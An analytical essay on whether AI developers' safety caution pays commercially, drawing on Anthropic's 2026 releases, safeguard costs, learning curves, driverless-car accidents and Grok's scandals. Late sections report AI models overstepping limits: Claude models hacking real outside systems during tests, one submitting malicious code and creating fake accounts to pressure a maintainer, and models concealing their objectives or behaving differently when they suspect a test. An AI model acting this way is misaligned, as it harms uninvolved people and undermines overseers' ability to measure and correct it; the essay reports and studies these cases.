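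The researchers have influence because they are scarce. The most sought-after receive pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep these researchers. But Curi presents OpenAI's dismissal of three employees on 1 October as a limit on dissent. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and breaking the trust needed to keep its systems safe, and nothing Curi reports contradicts this.

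In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to defeat a board that claimed to be protecting the mission. In 2026 some of them used similar leverage to push for more caution. On both occasions, employees' wishes mattered more than those of the mission's formal guardians. Anthropic has partly built employee influence into its structure by giving employees their own class of shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described this class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

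If staff are the real check on a developer, it stays careful for as long as it keeps hiring people who would object, which is hard during rapid growth. This check is also not unique to Anthropic, because researchers with the same worries work at OpenAI and Google and can move between all three.

### How far rivals have copied

Safety frameworks spread quickly, but not mainly through competition.

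| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17, 23 |

Anthropic helped to show that a framework was feasible, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been following its example, although METR's founders had already been developing the idea and offering it to everyone. A summit deadline more simply explains the cluster in February 2025. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris that February. California then made publication compulsory for large developers from January 2026. Most companies met the deadlines that governments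 set.

Companies that copied the document did not always adopt the practice. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its three-month deadline for a final version, and released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, which published a report in August. Google had a framework and a large safety team, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 some weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. General Motors had similarly installed Toyota's cords in plants where supervisors yelled at anyone who pulled them.

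Some practices spread among the leading developers. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make one. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent two months later. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, since their models were reaching the same abilities at about the same time. But OpenAI clearly had the people and tests to act within weeks, so Anthropic's lead in this practice was short.

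Developers also copied each other's escape clauses, which shows that imitation can weaken safety commitments as well as strengthen them. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had done six months earlier. By 2026 the reviewers for the safety index thought that four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause.

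### Whether a company can win a race it wants others to join

The race to the top succeeds when rivals adopt a safer practice, but the practice then stops setting its inventor apart. Suppose a new practice costs $60 million to develop and brings in $10 million a month until rivals copy it. The inventor makes a profit of $30 million if copying takes nine months, but loses $30 million if it takes three. The public is better off in the second case, because rivals become safer six months earlier.

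A company can stay ahead by continuing to introduce new practices. If it introduces one every three months and rivals need nine months to copy each, it always has three that they lack. If they learn to copy in three months, it has only one. In both cases the industry gains four new practices a year. But the faster rivals copy, the less each practice earns, and a company that wanted only profit would stop developing them once copying took less than six months. Anthropic might continue for the sake of its mission. It would then be paying for safety with earnings from something else, such as better coding tools, and its safety practices would not be the source of its lead.

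Many important precautions earn nothing, even at first. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also frustrates some legitimate biologists, so rivals have no commercial reason to adopt it. They may adopt it anyway to avoid looking bad or because a law requires it. Otherwise, the developer that invented the filter bears the cost alone for as long as it keeps it. The race to the top therefore works best for practices that pay for themselves or are embarrassing to lack, which competitors might well have discovered anyway.

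Calvin's list includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which Amodei conceded the company could have handled better. According to this remark, safety requires commercial leadership. A company that believes this has a reason to drop any precaution that threatens its lead, and the precautions that rivals refuse to copy are the most likely to threaten it.

Management scholars call a company's ability to keep renewing what it does well a dynamic capability. This ability is a better basis for arguing that Anthropic has a lasting advantage than any single practice, since interpretability, frameworks and biological safeguards have all spread to other developers while Anthropic has kept the top place in the safety index. But as the strategy scholar David Collis pointed out in 1994, a rival can also become better at improving, so the argument needs a reason why this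 ability is harder to copy than any single practice. One reason is that a leader can keep improving while rivals learn its earlier methods, as Toyota did while General Motors was learning from it. But Toyota's managers tended to stay for their whole careers, whereas Anthropic's best people can leave to join or start a competitor, as its founders did when they left OpenAI.

It is also unclear how often Anthropic goes first. It restricted the release of Mythos Preview, but OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months and released it in stages. Anthropic's promise to host outside evaluators was a bolder step, but Altman matched it within hours, so the promise itself gave Anthropic no lead. Anthropic could still gain one if its evaluators start sooner and see more, and if its managers are willing to act on what they report.

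## What care costs in speed, and whether operating experience repays it

Starting early with outside evaluators will give Anthropic a lead only if the experience it gains is worth more than the time it loses. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains". But a prospectus has to list almost everything that might go wrong, so the warning gives little idea of how much time Anthropic loses. Its 2026 releases are more informative.

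### The 62 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5

By 8 April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided against a general release. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead offered the model to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, with $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of significant vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. The restricted release gave defenders a chance to repair them first.

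Before selling such a model to everyone, Anthropic wanted filters that could block its most dangerous answers. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's plan to test the filters first on a new Claude Opus model, which posed less risk. He thought the danger was credible and the extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable routes questions about cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8. Approved partners could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer of these limits.

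While Anthropic delayed its new model, Meta released Muse Spark in April and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 by June. Anthropic's model still topped Artificial Analysis's index on release, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic gave up time in which it could have sold the best model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 148 days after 8 April, and for 62 of those days Anthropic had no Mythos-class model on general sale. Its second-quarter revenue averaged about $3.9 billion a month. If general access would have raised that by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the delay cost roughly $0.8 billion in revenue.

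Caution may not explain all 62 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Fable cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, so few customers might have paid for the earlier model anyway. Anthropic was also short of computing power that summer. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also attracts a lot of attention. Thompson has some sympathy for cynics who see scaremongering as marketing, and points out that Anthropic went from withholding Mythos to selling Fable in two months. That timing would also make sense if the filters took two months to get ready.

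### How customers changed a safeguard

Checking each request separately can miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking steps. In September Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). An automated monitor has to compare activity across days and accounts to spot such attacks, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days.

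The data retention rule overrode agreements under which some customers' data was deleted immediately. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft and other companies restricted their staff's use of the new models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a bank that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify its clients and rewrite contracts. Many companies are also subject to rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and these would exclude an Anthropic employee checking a suspicious conversation.

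At the start of September, after 12 weeks, Anthropic announced a remedy that it had designed with more than 100 customers. The system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated monitor searches the records for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer's security staff, and no Anthropic employee reads the conversations.

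The replacement safeguard did not enter public beta until November. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company let eligible customers use Fable for internal work with no data retention well before then. It still filtered individual requests, but without stored records it could not monitor these customers' use across sessions, which had been the reason for the retention rule. Anthropic evidently judged that keeping the original precaution until November would be too costly commercially.

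OpenAI seems to have avoided much of this trouble. Willing reports that it announced a similar system in August, before it put Astra on general sale. OpenAI could watch Anthropic's customers complain in public and design its own release accordingly. Anthropic probably knows more about what a particular bank's lawyers will accept, but even after three months of friction, it was not the first to announce a solution.

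Nobody has published an estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost over data retention. Mowshowitz blamed data retention for part of the third-quarter slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, Anthropic would have added about $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, still less than the $6.8 billion it added the quarter before. The price cuts and discounts therefore explain less than half of the $1.4 billion difference between the two quarters, and data retention could explain some of the rest.

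### What filters and tests cost

Safety filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured both effects in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Their filters were separate models that read a user's request and the main model's answer, and stopped the exchange if it looked dangerous. In tests with artificial attacks, the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

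A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), also from Anthropic, described a design that needs less computation. A light check monitors the main model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a filter that uses more computation. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, or about 500 per million, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million under the old one. Anthropic estimated that it added about 1% to the computation needed. A company that spends $10 billion a year running its models would pay about $100 million for the new filters, compared with $2.4 billion for the old ones.

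This is a large saving, though it probably came as much from research as from experience of running filters. The method is also hard to keep from rivals. In the same month, *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described similar lightweight checks and their use in Google's own products.

The filters on Fable affect more people. Forrester reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable passes a question to the older model in under 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, the filters cover a wider range of subjects, and the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Some of the questions are also presumably dangerous. But the effect varies widely between users, which an average doesn't show. A law firm may never notice the filters, while a company that looks for security flaws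 for clients could trigger them all day.

Testing takes time as well as money, and developers publish no standard figures for it. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its model o3, while METR had about three weeks with it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing its pause. A shorter period does not have to mean less care, because automated tests now do more in a day than they did in 2023, but some of the testers told the Financial Times that the process had become less thorough.

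A developer can also train its next model while it tests the current one. In that case, three weeks of testing make every release three weeks late, but the delays do not accumulate. A pause on internal use, like OpenAI's with Astra, may cause more delay because it can also slow work on the next model.

### What new models earn

Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus that models released within six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, or more than $13.6 billion of $17.0 billion. On its face, the figure strongly supports the view that careful developers lose to faster ones, because a company that depends this much on new models would lose substantial revenue by releasing them late.

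However, the figure overstates the cost of a delay, because many customers would have kept paying for the older model. For example, a customer might spend $100 a month on an old model and $120 on its replacement. The whole $120 counts as revenue from the new model, but Anthropic loses only $20 for each month the replacement is late. It loses the full $120 only if the customer switches to a rival instead of waiting.

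How much a delay hurts a developer therefore depends heavily on what competitors are selling at the time. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could hold Mythos back for nine weeks and still come out ahead. By November, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places, the same delay would have given customers a much stronger reason to leave.

The 80% figure also weakens the case that experience protects a careful company. If most customers stop using a model within months, what its developer has learned about that model's particular faults soon loses most of its value.

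### Learning and forgetting

People usually get better at a task by repeating it. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright showed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time a factory's total output doubled. Economists call this learning by doing and write the relationship as

cost of the nth unit = C × n^(−b),

where C is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast the factory learns. A fall of 20% per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If the first aeroplane takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. For an AI developer, a "unit" could be one investigated incident or one round of tests.

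In this formula, experience never fades. C. Lanier Benkard tested that assumption in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using records of the labour needed for each of the roughly 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners Lockheed built. Annual output fell from around 40 in the mid-1970s to fewer than 10 in 1978, and the labour needed per aircraft rose. The simple learning curve cannot account for this rise, because cumulative output never falls.

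Benkard's explanation was that the company forgot. He replaced total output with a stock of experience, E, that shrinks a little every month:

E next month = λ × E this month + this month's output,

and made unit cost depend on E instead of n. He estimated λ at about 0.96, so only about 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year was left at the end of it. Workers who left or changed jobs probably took much of the rest with them. Benkard also found that when Lockheed introduced a new version of the aircraft, experience with the earlier version carried over only in part.

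Estimates of how quickly organisations forget what they have learned vary a lot. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated that American shipyards building Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War lost about 25% of their experience every month. Thompson (2007) examined better records and found a much lower rate.

In *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (1993), Richard Lester and Mark McCabe compared how reactor operators learned from experience in France, where a single company ran more than 50 reactors built to a few standard designs, and in the United States, where about 50 utilities ran some 110 reactors of many different designs. Operators learned from neighbouring reactors on the same site as well as from their own. The French structure let operators use more of each other's experience, and Lester and McCabe attributed a substantial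 part of France's better performance to it. An AI developer that keeps the same basic design from one model to the next should likewise be able to reuse more of what it has learned.

### How long a two-year head start lasts

Benkard's version of the curve can show how quickly a careful developer would lose its lead in experience. In this illustration, developer A has handled incidents at a steady rate for two years when developer B starts doing so at the same rate. Both learn at 20% per doubling. If R is the share of experience that survives a year, then t years after B starts,

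A's experience ÷ B's experience = (1 − R^(t+2)) ÷ (1 − R^t).

A's cost per incident, as a fraction of B's, is this ratio raised to the power −0.32.

| Experience lost | A's cost advantage after 1 year | After 3 years | Time until it falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 11.6 years |
| 10% a year | 27% | 12% | 7 years |
| 39% a year (Benkard) | 20% | 5% | 3.1 years |
| 25% a month (Argote and colleagues) | 1% | 0% | 7 months |

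At the low rate of forgetting, 10% a year, the two-year head start keeps some value for seven years. That is about as close to a lasting advantage as a developer could hope for in an industry where models last a few months. If the rate is 25% a month, the advantage is gone before B has replaced its second model.

Whether such an edge makes up for the cost of a delay depends on how much a developer spends on incident response, monitoring and testing. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter. If this work made up 10% of that, a 20% saving would be worth $350 million a quarter and cover the $0.8 billion from the earlier illustration in a little over two quarters. If it made up 1%, the edge would fade before the savings covered the cost. Both shares are guesses, and the calculation leaves out any accidents that experience prevents.

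Forgetting also makes current volume more important than a long history. If B handles twice as many incidents as A from the day it starts, it catches up after two years when neither forgets anything. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, it catches up after one year and then keeps a cost advantage that approaches 20%. This favours developers with the most users, whether or not they have been careful for long, provided they investigate what goes wrong.

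### What survives a new model

No one has estimated a rate of forgetting for an AI developer, and it is probably different for each kind of experience.

Skill in incident response should last longest. A team that has had to trace what a model did, as Anthropic's did after the break-ins during tests in 2026, knows which logs to keep, how to cut off a model's access and whom to call. Most of this knowledge applies to any model, so the team loses it mainly when people leave or the company reorganises its systems.

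Misuse detection partly carries over from one model to the next. Criminals do not change their habits just because a developer releases a new model, so a monitor that has learned to recognise stolen credentials remains useful. But engineers have to retrain the light filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for each new model, because the filters rely on a particular model's internal activity. A more capable model also makes new kinds of attack possible, and past cases are a poor guide to those.

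Individual tests become obsolete fastest, because a test cannot distinguish between new models once they can all do what it was designed to detect. The skill of designing tests stays useful for longer, but models can undermine it by hiding their flaws, which Lockheed's airliners could not do. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

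Anthropic's remedy for the retention dispute also limits what the company can learn. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's staff cannot view conversations stored under the new system, and that the company does not use them to train its models or filters. When customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards. These customers are among Anthropic's most demanding, and it has kept them partly by giving up the chance to study their traffic in detail. The remedy is also some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic introduced retention to obtain valuable data, although the company changed its approach only after customers objected.

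### When AI systems do the work

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If AI agents also investigate incidents and design tests, a developer should lose less of what it learns. Engineers who resign take a good deal of unwritten knowledge with them, but an agent can leave a full record of what it tried for the next agent to read.

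A complete record is also easier to copy. Much of the case for a lasting lead rests on tacit knowledge, and a company has less of it when its agents write everything down. A thief, or an employee who changes jobs, could take years of recorded experience at once. A rival could also buy capable agents, some of them from Anthropic, and use them on its own incidents.

Faster learning shortens a head start even if both developers benefit equally. In the example with Benkard's rate of forgetting, A's advantage lasted 3.1 years. If AI lets both developers learn twice as much from each month of work from the day B starts, the advantage lasts about 2.1 years. If they learn ten times as much, it lasts less than eight months, because what A learned in the slow years is soon small compared with what either developer knows.

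A could still stay ahead if it keeps learning faster than B. To do that, it needs a supply of real cases, because simulated attacks only cover what someone has already thought of. It also needs managers who are willing to change a release in response to the findings, and having better agents does not make managers willing.

Handing incident investigations to AI agents can also weaken a company's ability to oversee those agents. Anthropic told investors that misaligned behaviour by its models in internal use could undermine its safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. To notice such behaviour, someone at the company has to be able to tell when an agent's incident report is wrong. People mostly acquire that judgment by investigating incidents themselves, so a company that automates all its investigations may save time for a year or two and then find that few of its staff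 can check the results.

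## Whether accidents punish careless developers and spare careful ones

Most of a developer's return on careful work may come from avoiding accidents. If a careless rival has an accident and loses its customers or its permission to operate, the careful developer may also gain those customers. This advantage exists only if accidents happen mostly to careless companies and outsiders blame the company responsible instead of the whole industry.

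Driverless cars are the closest comparison within AI. Several companies built similar systems over the same years, expanded at different speeds, and had accidents on public streets.

### Uber and Cruise

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. Its sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and kept reclassifying her. Uber's engineers had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever their software was driving.

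The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also found that Uber assessed risks badly, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about the complacency that sets in when a car mostly drives itself. It attributed all three failings to an "inadequate safety culture". Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

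The crash exposed carelessness at Uber, but the company's punishment was slow and incomplete. Arizona suspended its tests, and Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the operator, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Thirteen months after the crash, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investor SoftBank agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, which they valued at $7.25 billion. In August 2020 Uber was still promising to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December it handed the unit to a competitor, Aurora, in which it invested $400 million as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had cut deeply into Uber's main business, and it was shedding projects that lost money. The crash delayed the unit's work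 and damaged its reputation, but it was probably not the only reason for Uber's exit.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), fell much faster. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise, its car could not have avoided hitting her. The car then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her.

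Michigan Public (2024) reports that Cruise's first explanations to the public and regulators left out the dragging and focused on the other driver. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit about three weeks after the crash. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

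A law firm hired by Cruise interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us-versus-them mentality", according to Rogerson (2024) in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It did not conclude that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. But the legal scholar Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. By then the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident*. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

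Cruise's state and federal fines totalled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. Losing its permit did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers in its main market while its chief competitor still could. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

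A careful company could have had the same collision, since another driver caused it. But its software might have kept the car stopped afterwards, and it would almost certainly have told the regulator about the dragging on the first day. Cruise was punished mainly for how it handled the accident, so the penalty was more for weak governance than for unsafe cars.

### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and is now a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. It began limited service in Austin in 2024. Cruise expanded faster, adding Phoenix and Austin within about six months of charging its first driverless fares in San Francisco. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

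Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and concluded that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles were driven by systems that no longer exist.

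The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate estimate from crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, driverless companies had to report even minor scrapes that ordinary motorists would never mention, so IIHS counted only crashes serious enough that a person would typically tell the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

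The IIHS analysis is better evidence than Waymo's own, though it relies on mileage that Waymo volunteered. No other company disclosed its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, but without Cruise's mileage, outsiders can't tell from those counts whose cars were safer. The data therefore don't establish the common belief that Cruise failed because its cars crashed more often than Waymo's, though it may be true.

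They also provide little evidence about freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025. In May 2026, after its cars had driven into construction zones, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

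Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

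Waymo is the most experienced company in the industry, yet it encountered the same hazard again after spending about two months on a remedy. Its punishment was still mild compared with Cruise's. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and it kept running on city streets everywhere. The regulator may have been more lenient because Waymo had been more candid than Cruise, or because Waymo's cars had injured nobody.

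### Whether care explains the difference

Alphabet's wealth is an obvious alternative explanation for Waymo's survival. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024 and GM about $6 billion, so a driverless unit losing $2 billion a year would have cost Alphabet 2% of its profit and GM a third. A parent company that can ignore such losses can also afford to expand slowly, suspend a service and wait. But GM had been willing to spend over $10 billion before the crash and had not stopped for lack of money while Cruise was growing. Wealth probably explains Waymo's patience better than it explains why Cruise left the dragging out of its account of the crash.

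Sensors can't explain why Waymo did better than Cruise or Uber, because all three used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They could explain the difference between Waymo and Tesla, whose cars rely on cameras. Waymo's early start is harder to rule out as an explanation. It had worked on self-driving cars for four years when Cruise's founders began and for about six when Uber set up its unit, so it could work more slowly than either and still finish first. The racing model raises the same difficulty, because a team with a lead can be careful and still win.

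Luck also affects which company has an accident first. Suppose a careful company's cars have half as many serious accidents per mile as a careless rival's. If both companies drive the same distance, the careful one still has a one-in-three chance of having the first serious accident. If it drives four times as far as its rival, that chance rises to two in three. A single accident is therefore weak evidence of which company is careless, and the larger company is more exposed to bad luck.

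Tesla's case is still undecided. In July 2026 its head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That distance is too short to be strong evidence of safety. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles in the cities it studied. At that rate, a driver would have about a one-in-five chance of covering 380,000 miles without such a crash. Tesla also chose which incidents to count as notable.

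Tesla launched its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin that autumn. The cars crashed eight times in the first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the crashes happened at about 8 km/h or less while the cars were operating without a driver, and the two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a persistent critic of Tesla, calculates from federal reports that the company's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage. But much of his case concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software, which owners have to supervise.

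Tesla's self-driving cars are still on the road, and nobody outside the company can calculate their accident rate well enough to say whether they should be. If Tesla catches up with Waymo despite using fewer sensors and having a shorter record, that would be strong evidence against the idea that caution wins this market. If it has an accident like Uber's before then, people will say that caution won, perhaps too confidently, because such accidents depend so much on luck.

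Uber and Cruise show that weak governance can contribute to a company's failure. Waymo may have succeeded because it was careful, but its wealth and long head start could also explain both why it succeeded and why it could be careful.

### When AI models broke into real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

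Other developers had similar trouble. CNN reported Meta's incident in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside targets.

The number of incidents a developer discloses depends partly on how many tests it runs, how hard it looks and how much it publishes. Anthropic, which had the top safety rating, disclosed at least as many of these incidents as any other developer, but that is weak evidence that governance failed to prevent them. If one developer has 10 incidents, finds 8 and publishes all of them, while another has 20, finds 5 and publishes 2, the first discloses four times as many despite having half as many. The Californian inspection study avoided employers' injury logs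 for a similar reason, because employers that keep good records can appear more dangerous.

It is also hard to tell which developers found their incidents sooner. Anthropic's first disclosure came before the news about Meta and Google, but a company can find an incident long before announcing it. Outsiders discovered one incident, which happened in July while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

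*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that when staff replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be partly an effect of the test. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

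Anthropic's candour is the best argument for its governance here. It published a judgment that its own models had behaved badly, whereas Cruise let regulators believe that its car had only hit someone. But candour doesn't show that Anthropic took enough care beforehand. A strong safety culture should catch a mistake as basic as accidentally connecting a hacking test to the internet, and should catch it before it leads to four incidents.

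None of this had an obvious commercial cost. Anthropic made all four disclosures in the third quarter, but its revenue kept rising that quarter and its share sale in November set a record. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but competition from OpenAI's Astra, the dispute over data retention and price cuts are more direct explanations. OpenAI released Astra in the same period and was soon in second place. Customers had little reason of their own to leave, because the models had mostly entered other people's systems. No American agency had issued these developers a permit that it could suspend.

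### Grok's scandals

The chatbot Grok is a better test of whether the market punishes an AI developer, because its failures were public and xAI was plainly responsible. In July 2025, after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. The Pentagon still announced its contract with xAI six days after the posts.

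Wired reported that officials had dropped Grok from a planned offer of AI tools to civilian agencies because of the episode. But in September the government agreed to offer Grok to those agencies after all, so the penalty lasted a few weeks.

A more serious scandal began at the end of December 2025, when X users had Grok alter photographs of real women and some children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI restricted the tool in mid-January.

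On 6 January, during the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Investors had probably committed the money before the scandal broke, but SpaceX still went ahead with its purchase of xAI in February, at a valuation of $250 billion. In June, investors bought a record amount of SpaceX's shares.

xAI may have paid in customers it never won. Its revenue in mid-2026 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, and a bank choosing a chatbot for its staff could easily have been put off by Grok's history. But xAI also entered the business market late, so the scandals' share of that gap is unknown. What is clear is that two notorious failures in seven months did not cut off its capital. The people Grok harmed were mostly not its customers, and its owner could afford to wait for the anger to pass. Cruise had rich backers too, but California could take its cars off the road.

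### How one company's accident hurts its rivals

A careful company gains from a competitor's accident only if outsiders can see that it is more careful. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Toyota and Nvidia suspended their own tests on public roads. Waymo continued testing, and its chief executive said he was confident its cars could have handled the situation. US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because they expected the public not to distinguish careful operators from careless ones.

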